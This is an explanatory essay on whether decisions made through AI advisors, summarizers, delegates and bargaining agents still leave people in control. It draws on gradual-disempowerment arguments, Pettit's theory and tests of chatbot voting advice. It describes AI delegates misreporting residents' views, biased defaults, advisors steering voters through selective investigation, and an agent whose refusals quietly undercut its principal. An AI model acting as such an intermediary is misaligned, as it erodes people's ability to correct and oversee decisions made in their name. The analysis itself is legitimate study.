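# Whether steering society through AI advisors and delegates still counts as human control

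## The question and the four kinds of AI intermediary

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend or in keeping with what people value. Most work on it concerns a single system and the people who build or use it. Some writers on AI risk also apply the word to whole societies, because a country full of obedient AI systems could still end up in a condition that none of its people chose. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that perfect alignment to a fixed target at one level of organization may leave severe risks to society in place.

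On a control-based definition, an AI-shaped society is misaligned when its people lose the collective capacity to steer it, even if they are comfortable. This definition is easy to apply where AI systems run things and nobody consults the public. It is much harder to apply where people still make the decisions, but do so through AI systems that advise them, summarize their views, vote for them or bargain for them. These systems are intermediaries. An intermediary is any person or system that stands between what people want and the decision somebody makes in their name. Its principal is the person or body it acts for.

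### Why societies have served their people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument behind the control-based definition. It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states are currently fairly well aligned with what humans want, and that two mechanisms keep them so. The explicit mechanism is that people vote, strike, boycott companies and choose what to buy. The implicit one is that institutions serve people because they need people to run.

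A state, for instance, needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a population that mostly obeys the law voluntarily. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, credit this dependence with much of the growth of inclusive government. A country that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit pressure matters more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it.

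AI could weaken both mechanisms. If AI systems do most of the work, the state can fund itself by taxing AI profits and has less reason to care whether its citizens are educated or content. Automated police do not refuse orders. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms and ministries that hand work to AI gain an advantage over those that hold back. Nor can one part of society be relied on to rescue another. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, that solves an economic problem but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their labor or taxes.

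The nearest thing to historical evidence is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources, taxes its citizens lightly and tends to be less accountable to them. The comparison is loose and covers only one part of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because oil money replaces citizens' taxes but not the people who staff the ministries and the army. The rest of the argument is reasoning about incentives, and it depends on how far AI actually replaces people.

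In the milder of their two scenarios, which they call relative disempowerment, life may look good: crime falls, public services improve and elections continue. But politicians increasingly turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is, until the important decisions have little connection to citizens or to the politicians themselves. In the harsher scenario, absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms or struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy.

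### Being served and being in control

In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively, rather than as control. They bring in control at the end of their argument, where they call people disempowered if they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Under a control-based definition, alignment depends on whether people end up in that state.

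A society can satisfy people's wants without leaving them in control. Kulveit and colleagues count relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even if living standards don't fall below today's level, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward ends of its own choosing. Control is also a better test than satisfaction because what people want depends partly on their culture, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, and in their scenarios AI systems come to produce much of that culture. A society could score very well on satisfaction by shaping people's wants and then meeting them. People who still have control also have some chance of noticing a mistake and undoing it.

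However, people who have control can use it badly. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural shifts. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may therefore see control as just a useful safeguard.

Writers who do put control first disagree about what it consists of. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, warned of "collective disempowerment". They were concerned with the loss of collective self-governance, which they define as "the capacity and ongoing act of deciding collectively how to govern one's community". The words "ongoing act" matter for AI intermediaries because people can keep the capacity to govern themselves without using it. If the residents of a town could dismiss their AI delegates on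 any day, but had not discussed a local question among themselves for a decade, they would be self-governing under a definition that mentioned only capacity, but probably not under this one.

By contrast, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. By this definition, people can be in control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI systems around them. Steering through intermediaries could therefore count as control, provided that the goals are people's own. Tests of control address what it takes to establish that.

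Chin and colleagues also point out that one group may have control in a situation where another has lost it. The phrase "its people" in the control-based definition obscures this. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats it as central, arguing that alignment research has to identify which humans and which values count, and through what processes people keep negotiating them. A system might be called "aligned" if its goals were set through a fair and open procedure, even while people continued to disagree about what those goals should be. But according to the paper's framework, agreement on procedure would leave other sources of misalignment in place.

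### AI delegates as symptom and as remedy

Kulveit and colleagues end with a list of possible countermeasures. One of their suggestions for strengthening human influence is AI delegates that "can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" and keep up with the competition that is displacing humans. If people lose influence because they are slower and more expensive than machines, then machines that speak for them might win some of it back.

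Kulveit and colleagues treat politicians' reliance on AI advice when making law as a sign of disempowerment, but they treat AI systems that stand between citizens and the assembly as a remedy. It is not obvious why the two cases should differ. They acknowledge the difficulty, listing as an open research question how to distinguish beneficial AI augmentation of human capabilities from problematic displacement of human influence.

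The presence of an AI system between people and a decision is not enough to show that they have lost control of it. Voters have always relied on newspapers and parties, and ministers on civil servants, so if all mediation removed control, no large society would ever have steered itself. Anyone who claims that AI staff remove control when human staff do not needs a separate argument that the two differ in some way that matters for control.

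The opposite view, that people are in control whenever their intermediaries deliver what they want, again equates control with satisfaction. If a system predicted a town's majority view so accurately that the council stopped holding votes, the residents would still get the decisions they would have made. But they could not vote to correct the system if it began to err or to serve someone else.

Even a faithful delegate addresses only one of the two problems in Kulveit and colleagues' account. It strengthens the explicit mechanism by helping people speak and vote, but it doesn't make the state need them. A government that could run without its citizens' taxes and labor could, in principle, also ignore their delegates' votes. If delegates take over work that citizens used to do in meetings and on committees, institutions may depend on human participation even less.

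### Advisors, summarizers, delegates and bargaining agents

AI intermediaries do different jobs, and human intent can go astray in each at a different point.

An advisor informs or recommends, and the principal makes the choice. A voter uses an advisor when she asks a chatbot which side of a referendum fits her views on housing and then marks the ballot herself. The minister in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario also uses one. An advisor can influence the choice only by changing what the principal believes. The voter can ignore the advice, ask somebody else or change her mind in the polling booth.

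A summarizer condenses many people's views into a text or result for those who decide. Suppose a transport ministry asks the public about a new road and receives 40,000 replies. The minister won't read them, but will read a dozen-page summary written by a language model. The people who replied chose their own words, but the minister sees only a selection from them, and each person may have no way of telling whether her point was included.

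A delegate speaks, ranks options or votes in place of the person it represents. For example, a nurse who works nights cannot attend the town meeting on a bicycle lane, so she tells an AI system what she thinks about traffic and parking, and it takes part for her. She may learn the result the next morning. The system performs the political act itself, and if it has misunderstood her, she has no later step at which she would naturally catch the error.

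A bargaining agent makes deals with other parties, or with their agents, for its principal. Households near a planned wind farm might each send one to negotiate compensation with the developer's agent. In bargaining, unlike voting, the principal seldom gets exactly what she asked for, even with an excellent negotiator. A disappointing deal could mean that the agent served her badly or that the developer had more bargaining power.

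One product can do several of these jobs within an hour. It may suggest a goal to its user, look up the options, recommend one and then act on it, so its advice helps form the wishes it carries out.

### Instructions and judgment

Political theorists argued about delegates long before AI. In November 1774, Bristol elected two members of Parliament who disagreed about how much control voters should have over them. Henry Cruger accepted that voters had a right to instruct their members. Edmund Burke told the voters that he owed them his judgment as well as his work, and that he would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. He objected to binding instructions partly because they would make debate in Parliament pointless, since the people deciding would be hundreds of miles from the people hearing the arguments.

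The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), called this dispute the "mandate-independence controversy". One side holds that a representative must do what constituents want, and the other that a representative must do what seems best for them after hearing the case. Pitkin thought that each side was partly right about what representation means. Someone whose conduct has no connection to the constituents' wishes does not represent them, and neither does someone who cannot act independently. A representative may depart from those wishes, but not persistently, and must explain any departure to the constituents.

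Kulveit and colleagues' phrase for the ideal AI delegate combines the two positions. "Interest" is the trusted representative's standard, while "high fidelity" sounds more like the instructed one's. Anyone building delegates has to choose one standard or a mixture of the two. Suppose someone at the meeting points out that the bicycle lane would block ambulances, which the nurse never considered. A strictly instructed delegate votes as she told it to, or abstains. A trusted one estimates what she would think if she had heard the same evidence, and its answer may be right, but it is no longer simply hers. Bargaining makes some discretion unavoidable, because a principal cannot write a reply to every offer in advance.

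Burke's career also illustrates how a trusted representative's independence has usually depended on voters' power to remove him. Bristol's voters did not control how he voted in Parliament, but they could decide whether he kept his seat. By 1780 he had lost so much support there that he withdrew from the contest.

### Personal agents and the call for human control

Millions of people have begun to use AI systems that act for them. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) presents Muse as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up by 21 October 2026, six weeks after its launch. Setting up an agent is a weak sign of relying on it, and only a quarter of those people used theirs daily. *Meta's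 Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* (The Information) cites internal data from a few weeks after the launch showing that over 3 million people prompted it at least once a week. OpenAI's rival agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots had required a $100 plan until 2 December, when OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month and extended them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

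People most often use Muse for shopping. Shopping is very different from voting, but Muse's commercial arrangements already raise the question of whom an intermediary serves. Muse is free for ordinary use, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale. A political advisor that earned a fee from the campaigns it recommended would alarm most voters. Osmonbekov notes that delegating the search to Muse gives Meta more influence over which sellers people find. Meta is also working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents, which would make it routine for buyers and sellers to bargain through agents.

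Governments have started to speak of human control as a principle. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told the parliamentary Liaison Committee that humans must always keep control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, lists four guardrails he wants other countries to agree on. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

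Burnham's statement is about AI systems that could build and improve themselves without human direction. He does not address decisions that people or officials reach through AI advisors or delegates. He comes closest when he says that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future, but he does not specify how far those governments may rely on AI to make their decisions. A minister who signed whatever an AI advisor drafted could satisfy the wording of the first guardrail, as long as the drafts were what the minister had asked for and someone could intervene when they went wrong.

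## What it takes for control to pass through an intermediary

A control-based definition needs a rule for when people keep control while acting through an intermediary, or it can't classify a minister who signs whatever an AI advisor drafts. One option is an authorization rule, under which people keep control as long as they appointed the intermediary and can dismiss it. Under an unaided-judgment rule, they would control only what they decide without an intermediary's help. Under a responsiveness rule, they would have control to the degree that outcomes respond to what they want, through a process they can understand and correct.

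These rules give different results in ordinary cases. Suppose a town lets AI delegates vote on local spending on its residents' behalf. Residents can switch their delegates off at any time but rarely check how the delegates vote. The town is self-governing under the authorization rule but not under the unaided-judgment rule. Applying the responsiveness rule requires knowing how the delegates would vote if the residents changed their minds.

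### Authorization and dismissal

People already apply something like the authorization rule to lawyers and members of Parliament. A client does not need to follow everything her lawyer does, because she can dismiss him. The rule is also easy to apply, since it requires only a valid appointment and a working procedure for dismissal.

However, people can authorize an arrangement that leaves them without control. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, describes the slave contract of classical Rome, which a foreigner might enter more or less voluntarily to live in the city. From then on, he lived under somebody else's will. A right to leave would have helped him only if he had somewhere better to go. Pettit says of workers and citizens that people who can move freely between masters still have a master. A town that could replace its AI delegates only with other companies' products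 built on the same model would have a similar problem.

Dismissal also depends on people knowing when to use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that democracies can delegate to central banks and regulators because legislatures and voters can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. If an AI system understood its principals far better than they understood it, they could not monitor it in this way.

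The failure doesn't require a very capable system. Suppose the town's delegates treat every resident who has never mentioned buses as an opponent of bus subsidies. Residents see the totals and conclude that their neighbors dislike buses. They authorized the delegates and could switch them off at any time, but nothing they see gives them a reason to. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on a platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, warns that such misrepresentation may be invisible to the people it affects.

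A defender of the authorization rule could reply that the power to dismiss a delegate counts only if residents are informed. This amendment is sensible, but it removes most of the rule's simplicity. To be informed, residents have to know whether their delegates' votes follow their wishes, which is the responsiveness rule's criterion.

### Unaided judgment

The unaided-judgment rule is a response to the worry that an advisor may have shaped people's views before they decide anything. In the debate on autonomous weapons, which popularized the phrase "meaningful human control", some critics of these weapons make a related demand that a human operator make a decision close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, disagree because they think people can control an outcome through machines and from a distance in space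 and time. A human decision at the last moment also does not guarantee control, since an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on decides very little.

One of their examples, the collision avoidance system on airliners, is a good argument against the unaided-judgment rule. These systems coordinate with nearby aircraft and steer them apart in an emergency. Pilots defer to the system by default because they have only a split second to react, but they can override it, for instance when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden his. Under the rule, a pilot loses control whenever she relies on the system. Yet she wants to avoid a collision, and the system makes her better able to do so.

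For a whole society, the rule also presupposes a collective will that can be observed apart from the procedure that represents it. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that nobody can observe one that way. A poll depends on the assumption that a small sample stands for everyone, and on somebody's choice of questions. Pol.is, a platform where participants write statements and vote on one another's, identifies statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common. Language models that summarize opinions also reflect design choices. A society that banned AI summaries would still have to choose among the other procedures.

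The rule may still be right that some activities lose their value when people hand them over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences about AI agents, participants valued doing some activities for the experience itself. But they judged separately how much work an AI should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. Someone can want to keep that authority without wanting to do all the work leading up to a decision.

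### Influence and direction

The political philosopher Philip Pettit provides much of the theory behind the responsiveness rule. He belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that people are unfree when they live under another person's will, even if that person is kind. In his book *On the People's Terms*, he argues that a state can tax and coerce its citizens without dominating them only if they control it. In the chapter *Democratic influence*, Pettit (2012) divides control into two elements. People must have influence over what the government does, and they must use it to push the government in a suitable direction.

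People often influence what others do without directing it. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) retells Pettit's example of a man who stands in the road and tries to direct traffic with hand signals. If he is not a police officer, drivers may well brake or swerve around him, but they do not go where he points.

Pettit also requires that citizens share equally in this control, and that their influence be effective and not depend on anyone else's goodwill. The direction must be one that people are actually disposed to accept, whether or not they ought to. This stops experts from deciding for everyone what is acceptable, but it also makes the theory vulnerable to any intermediary that can change what people are disposed to accept.

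The condition about goodwill rules out the benevolent despot, who gives his subjects good laws only as long as he chooses to. It even rules out a committee that always decides on grounds that everyone recognizes as relevant. Pettit concludes that such a committee would still dominate people, because nothing forces it to decide that way. The same would be true of a council that predicted residents' wishes and chose to act on the predictions.

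Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and is designed to do everything citizens might wish. He doubts that any robot could keep up with changes in culture, technology and people's sense of their own interests. That doubt is weaker now than in 2019, since a language model can ask residents every week what they want. But Pettit adds that even a robot that kept up would raise the question of how people could challenge it or decide whether to keep it. Without a way to do so, later generations would live under the will of whoever installed it.

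Since people disagree, even a state they control together will often do things that some of them dislike. Pettit's test is whether the losers can see a decision as tough luck rather than the imposition of someone's will. A homeowner whose house loses value because of a zoning decision can see it as tough luck if she had the same influence over the process as everyone else. But she has a real grievance if her AI delegate wrongly reported that she supported the new zoning.

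### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask a different question, when people are responsible for what a machine does, but reach a similar account. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble across the street and know he should help, but his phobia keeps him indoors, so the process behind his behavior doesn't respond to reasons. When someone acts under brainwashing, the process may respond to reasons very well, but it isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from a single mind to a chain of people and machines.

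Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. They use "respond" in a counterfactual sense taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, meaning that if the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently to match. The number of devices or layers of software in between does not matter.

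A good record is not enough to satisfy this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and got new pictures right every time. It relied on the background, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in them, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her answerable for its effects. These two kinds of understanding can easily be split between different people. The company that sells a town its delegates may know that the delegates guess when a resident has said nothing on a subject, but assume that the council will allow for this. The council may accept responsibility for the result while believing that every vote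 reflects a resident's instruction. In that case nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

Neither condition specifies whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators instead of its users', and even while it pursues bad goals. An account of responsibility can allow this, but a control-based definition can't, because delegates that faithfully served the company that built them would count as under human control even though the people on whose behalf they voted did not control them. The responsiveness rule therefore has to specify that the relevant reasons are those of the society's own people, with something like Pettit's equal shares.

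The standard also has to require more than tracing does, because having one well-informed engineer does not give residents a way to correct their delegates. But it cannot require every resident to understand a neural network. Pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics whose work they could not do themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots must check that the system will let them do what they ought to do, or have others check it for them, and that designers must not make this unduly difficult. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, set a somewhat higher standard, requiring people to understand how the system makes decisions and to have working means of fixing its behavior. They also note that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition. For the town, a workable standard might be that each resident can see and change what her delegate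 does in her name, and that independent auditors can test the rest.

### Following instructions and missing the point

A system can respond perfectly to one kind of reason and ignore another. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio applied the tracking condition to cars that can switch between human and automated driving. They distinguish proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, from distal reasons, such as plans and values, which lie behind many actions. A car may slow down, merge and yield exactly when it should and still fail a driver whose plan was to get home safely rather than quickly.

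Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents widen this gap because they take many small actions that nobody reviews individually. They imagine an agent that handles the correspondence of a professor who leads a research group. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the calendar. The professor regards mentoring as one of her main duties and would reject this pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't have detected it from any single refusal.

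A political delegate could fail in the same way. A resident tells her delegate to keep local taxes down, and it follows that instruction in every vote, rejecting one small item of spending after another. By the end of the year the library has closed, which she would never have accepted.

As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. It states what the agent should pursue, what it may not do, which values bear on cases the rules leave open, and when it must hand a decision back. After the agent has worked within the agenda, the principal inspects the record and revises the agenda. Nobody can list all her values in advance, so most of the control comes from repeating this cycle. That seems manageable for one professor with one agent, but in a town, a harmful pattern may be spread over thousands of delegates, and no resident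 would find it by reading her own delegate's record.

Applying this account to politics raises another difficulty. Baum and colleagues adopt philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp's view that a system should track the reasons that really apply to its principal, not just those that happen to motivate her. That is plausible for the professor, who has duties to her students whether or not she feels like seeing them. But a political delegate built on this principle could vote against a resident's stated wishes because someone in her position had good reason to want something else. Burke would have approved of such a vote, while Cruger's supporters would have said that the delegate had stopped taking instructions.

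### A park or a road

The simplest way to judge a delegate is by agreement, which is how often its output matches what its principal wants. Another measure is responsiveness, which is how much the output changes when what the principal wants changes. A delegate can score well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose a town has 100 residents and a piece of empty land. Eighty residents want a park there and 20 want a road. Each resident has an AI delegate that votes on their behalf. If every delegate runs a program that always votes for the park, the votes match what 80% of the residents want and the majority gets its way. But the program doesn't respond to the residents' preferences, and would vote for the park even if all 100 wanted the road.

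Now suppose that each delegate copies its resident's view but makes a mistake 10% of the time. On average, the delegates of the 80 park supporters cast 72 votes for the park, and those of the 20 road supporters cast 2 more by mistake, for a total of 74. If 40 residents then switch from the park to the road, the park gets an average of 36 correct votes and 6 mistaken ones, and the road wins 58 to 42. In general, if *p* residents want the park, it gets 0.9*p* + 0.1(100 − *p*) = 10 + 0.8*p* votes on average, so eight votes move for every ten residents who change their minds. Errors could still decide a close contest. With 52 residents in favor and independent errors, the park would fail to win a majority roughly one time in three.

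Errors that favor one option are worse than random ones. A model default is what an AI model would choose if it knew nothing about its principal. Suppose the default is "park", and delegates fall back on it for a quarter of the residents who want the road, while reporting all the park supporters correctly. At first these delegates have the highest agreement, at 95%. After the 40 residents switch, 60 residents want the road, but the park still wins by 55 votes to 45.

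| Delegates | Park votes when 80 want the park | Agreement | Park votes when 40 want the park | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "park" | 100 | 80% | 100 | 40% |
| Copy with 10% random error | 74 | 90% | 42 | 90% |
| Turn a quarter of road supporters into park votes | 85 | 95% | 55 | 85% |

The delegates with the default still respond to residents. For every ten residents who change their minds, their votes move by 7.5, almost as much as those of the delegates with random errors. But the threshold has shifted, and the park now wins whenever more than a third of the town wants it. Delegates that always reported the opposite of their residents' views would be fully responsive but wrong every time, which is why Pettit requires direction as well as influence.

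Town-wide averages can also hide whom the delegates misreport. If a 10% error rate came from misreporting the same ten people at every vote, the totals might look much the same, but those ten would have no share in the town's control over its decisions.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe a general form of the "park" program's defect. They model an AI system as a voting rule, which takes a question and people's stated preferences and returns an outcome. Voting rules are commonly required to satisfy anonymity, which means treating all voters alike. A system that ignores everybody meets this requirement because it ignores them all equally. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest comparing a system's outcome with the one it would have produced without any input from people. If people prefer the outcome produced without their input,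 that input has made things worse. The "park" program would pass this test because its outcome is the same either way. An auditor can't tell from a single real vote whether the town's delegates respond to residents at all, even if the vote matches what residents wanted. To find out, the auditor could change a resident's stated view in a test copy and see whether the vote changes.

### Deference

The same reasoning applies to people who follow advice. Suppose two town councils have each accepted all 50 of their AI advisor's recommendations on road repairs. The first would have refused a proposal to close the only road to the school, while the second would have approved it. Their records are identical, but only the first council still has control over the roads. A high acceptance rate may mean that the advice was good or that nobody was reading it, and telling which requires knowing what the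 council would have done with bad advice.

People can also exercise control by deciding in advance to defer, as pilots do. Pettit gives the example of a man who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips abroad, so he hands his passport to a friend and tells him to return it only at a week's notice. When the friend later refuses to give it back for the weekend, the man is not under his friend's power, because the friend is following the man's own instructions. Baum and colleagues would say that the friend acts on the man's distal reason (to curb his spending) over his proximal one (to travel this weekend). A responsive delegate may therefore sometimes have to refuse an order, provided that its principal set the terms of the refusal and can change them.

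The comparison with a town is imperfect, since no resident sets the terms alone and some will have opposed them. Pettit answers that residents can share equally in setting and revising them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar standard to humanity as a whole. They say that delegation does not by itself disempower people, and that people can keep meaningful agency without supervising every action, but need institutions through which to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements. They also warn that many reasonable acts of delegation could together weaken those institutions, leaving people with formal authority (the right to decide) but without real authority over what is decided.

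### Where preferences come from

The responsiveness rule also has a counterexample. Suppose the 40 residents who switched from the park to the road did so because an AI advisor supplied by the road contractor falsely told them that the soil was poisonous. Their delegates then report the new views as accurately as the old ones, and the road wins with 58 votes. The outcome responded to what residents wanted, even though the contractor steered it by misleading them.

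Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that people who act under manipulation or indoctrination do respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. The ownership requirement in Fischer and Ravizza's theory addresses this case. So the responsiveness rule has to cover how people came to want something as well as how faithfully an intermediary passes it on. This matters most for intermediaries that shape the preferences they report.

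The rule cannot require preferences that nobody has influenced, because there are none. Revel and Pénigaud stress that the setting in which people decide always shapes what they prefer. If an AI advisor had changed the 40 residents' minds by showing them accurate figures on traffic accidents, few people would say that they had lost control. The difference is that these residents could have checked the figures, heard the case for the park from someone else and changed their minds again. A person who knowingly decides by coin toss can still be deciding in her own way, and the same might be true if she relies on an advisor whose workings and sponsors she knows about. The residents who heard about poisonous soil did not know that the contractor had supplied their advisor. The votes are the same as in the case with accurate figures, so an auditor who examined only the delegates would find nothing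 wrong in either case.

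## AI advisors to voters

A voter who asks a chatbot which party to support still marks the ballot herself, so she would count as fully in control under an authorization rule. The road contractor's advisor steered residents by lying about the soil, but economists have shown that an advisor can steer a choice without lying, even when the listener knows what the advisor wants.

### Advice from someone with other interests

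Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed an advisor who knows something the listener doesn't, wants a somewhat different decision than the listener does, and can make any claim without penalty. Suppose a voter has to decide how large a school bond to support. Only the advisor knows the right amount for her, which is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 100 million dollars. The advisor always wants her to support 10 million dollars more than that, and she knows this.

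If she took the advisor's figures at face value, the advisor would add 10 million to each. If she then subtracted 10 million, it would add 20 million, so she can't believe any exact figure. She can believe the advisor if it tells her only whether the right amount is below or above 30 million. She then picks the middle of the range, which is 15 million for "below" and 65 million for "above". If the right amount is exactly 30 million, the advisor's favorite outcome is 40 million, which is halfway between her two picks, so it has no preference between the answers. For any lower amount it prefers her to pick 15 million, and for any higher amount it prefers 65 million, so it tells the truth, but she learns very little from it.

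The further the advisor's wishes are from the voter's, the less it can credibly tell her. In the standard version of the model, each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the actual outcome and its favorite. If the gap between their wishes is a fraction *b* of the whole scale, the advisor can credibly distinguish *N* ranges only when 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. On a scale of 100 million dollars, a gap of 1 million allows seven ranges and a gap of 10 million allows two. With a gap of 25 million or more, she learns nothing from the advisor.

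The voter in this model loses information but is not misled, because she knows how far her advisor's interests differ from hers and allows for it. People who consult a chatbot about a referendum rarely know whether its developer has a stake in the result, or which result the developer prefers. If the voter wrongly believed that her advisor shared her interests, she would accept its inflated figures and support a bond 10 million dollars too large.

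### Choosing what to investigate

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models an advisor that cannot lie. The advisor chooses only what to investigate and must report whatever it finds. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely, so without an investigation he acquits everyone. A perfect investigation would produce 30 convictions.

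The prosecutor can get twice as many convictions with a less accurate investigation. He orders a test that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees an incriminating result, he correctly puts the chance of guilt at 30 in 60, or exactly 50%, and convicts. The prosecutor therefore wins convictions in 60% of cases, although 70% of defendants are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the test works and makes no mistake in his reasoning. If the test incriminated any more innocent people, the chance of guilt would fall below 50% and he would stop convicting.

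The judge gains nothing from this evidence. Without it, he would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, he correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so he is still right in 70.

A chatbot that tells a voter about a party also chooses what to look up. It might compare the party's record on only five issues out of fifty, and an accurate account of those five could change the mind of a voter who had been inclined against the party. If she checked each fact, she would find no error. She would have to find out what the chatbot left out, which is much harder. The courtroom example is an extreme case because the judge has only one source and can't ask for another test, whereas a voter can ask the chatbot more questions or look elsewhere.

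### Chatbots as voting guides

An advisor can also mislead voters even if it has no goal for the outcome. A week before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned people not to ask chatbots how to vote. It had run a test, described in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The authority used statements from two established online voting guides, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, to build voter profiles that each matched one party's positions. It then asked four chatbots for the three parties that best suited each profile. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check* that the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, and that there were 200 profiles per party.

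According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), the chatbots put either the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of the Greens and Labour, first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. An accurate guide would have put those two first in at most a fifth of cases, if at least ten parties took part and each supplied the same number of profiles. The chatbots almost never chose the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly. The CDA later won 18 of the 150 seats.

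The chatbots sent most left-wing profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA, most right-wing ones to the PVV, and almost none to parties in the center. The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect. The recommendations depended mostly on which side a voter was on. She could probably have changed her mind on several issues and received the same recommendation, as long as she stayed on the same side.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suspects that a language model picks whichever party seems a safe choice for each side, because it works by predicting likely text. Both favored parties were large and well known. However, the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, so prominence can't be the whole explanation. These patterns could have arisen without anyone at the four companies intending them.

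StemWijzer and Kieskompas ask voters about 30 statements and compare their answers with the parties' positions. The authority built its profiles from these statements, so the guides defined the right answer, and the test could not show whether the guides find the party a voter would choose after more thought. Whoever selects the 30 statements also has the kind of power the prosecutor has, but voters, journalists and the parties can inspect the selection and object to it. Van der Burgt points out that nobody outside the companies can work out why a chatbot gave a certain answer.

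Stephanie Brandl and two colleagues ran similar tests on newer models in February and March 2026, around the time of a Danish general election. The University of Copenhagen's summary of the study, *Researchers*, lists models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. When the models filled in a questionnaire written for candidates, their answers placed all of them in the center or to the left of it. The researchers also built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models to recommend parties for them. The models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never put the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first.

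These results show that a model's own political leaning poorly predicts its advice. Advice that simply followed that leaning would not have favored the Liberal Alliance. As in the Netherlands, a few parties seem to have gained voters from politically similar parties, though in Denmark one of the parties that gained was centrist. Both tests used constructed profiles, so neither shows what happens when real people argue with a chatbot, ignore it or ask it to explain itself.

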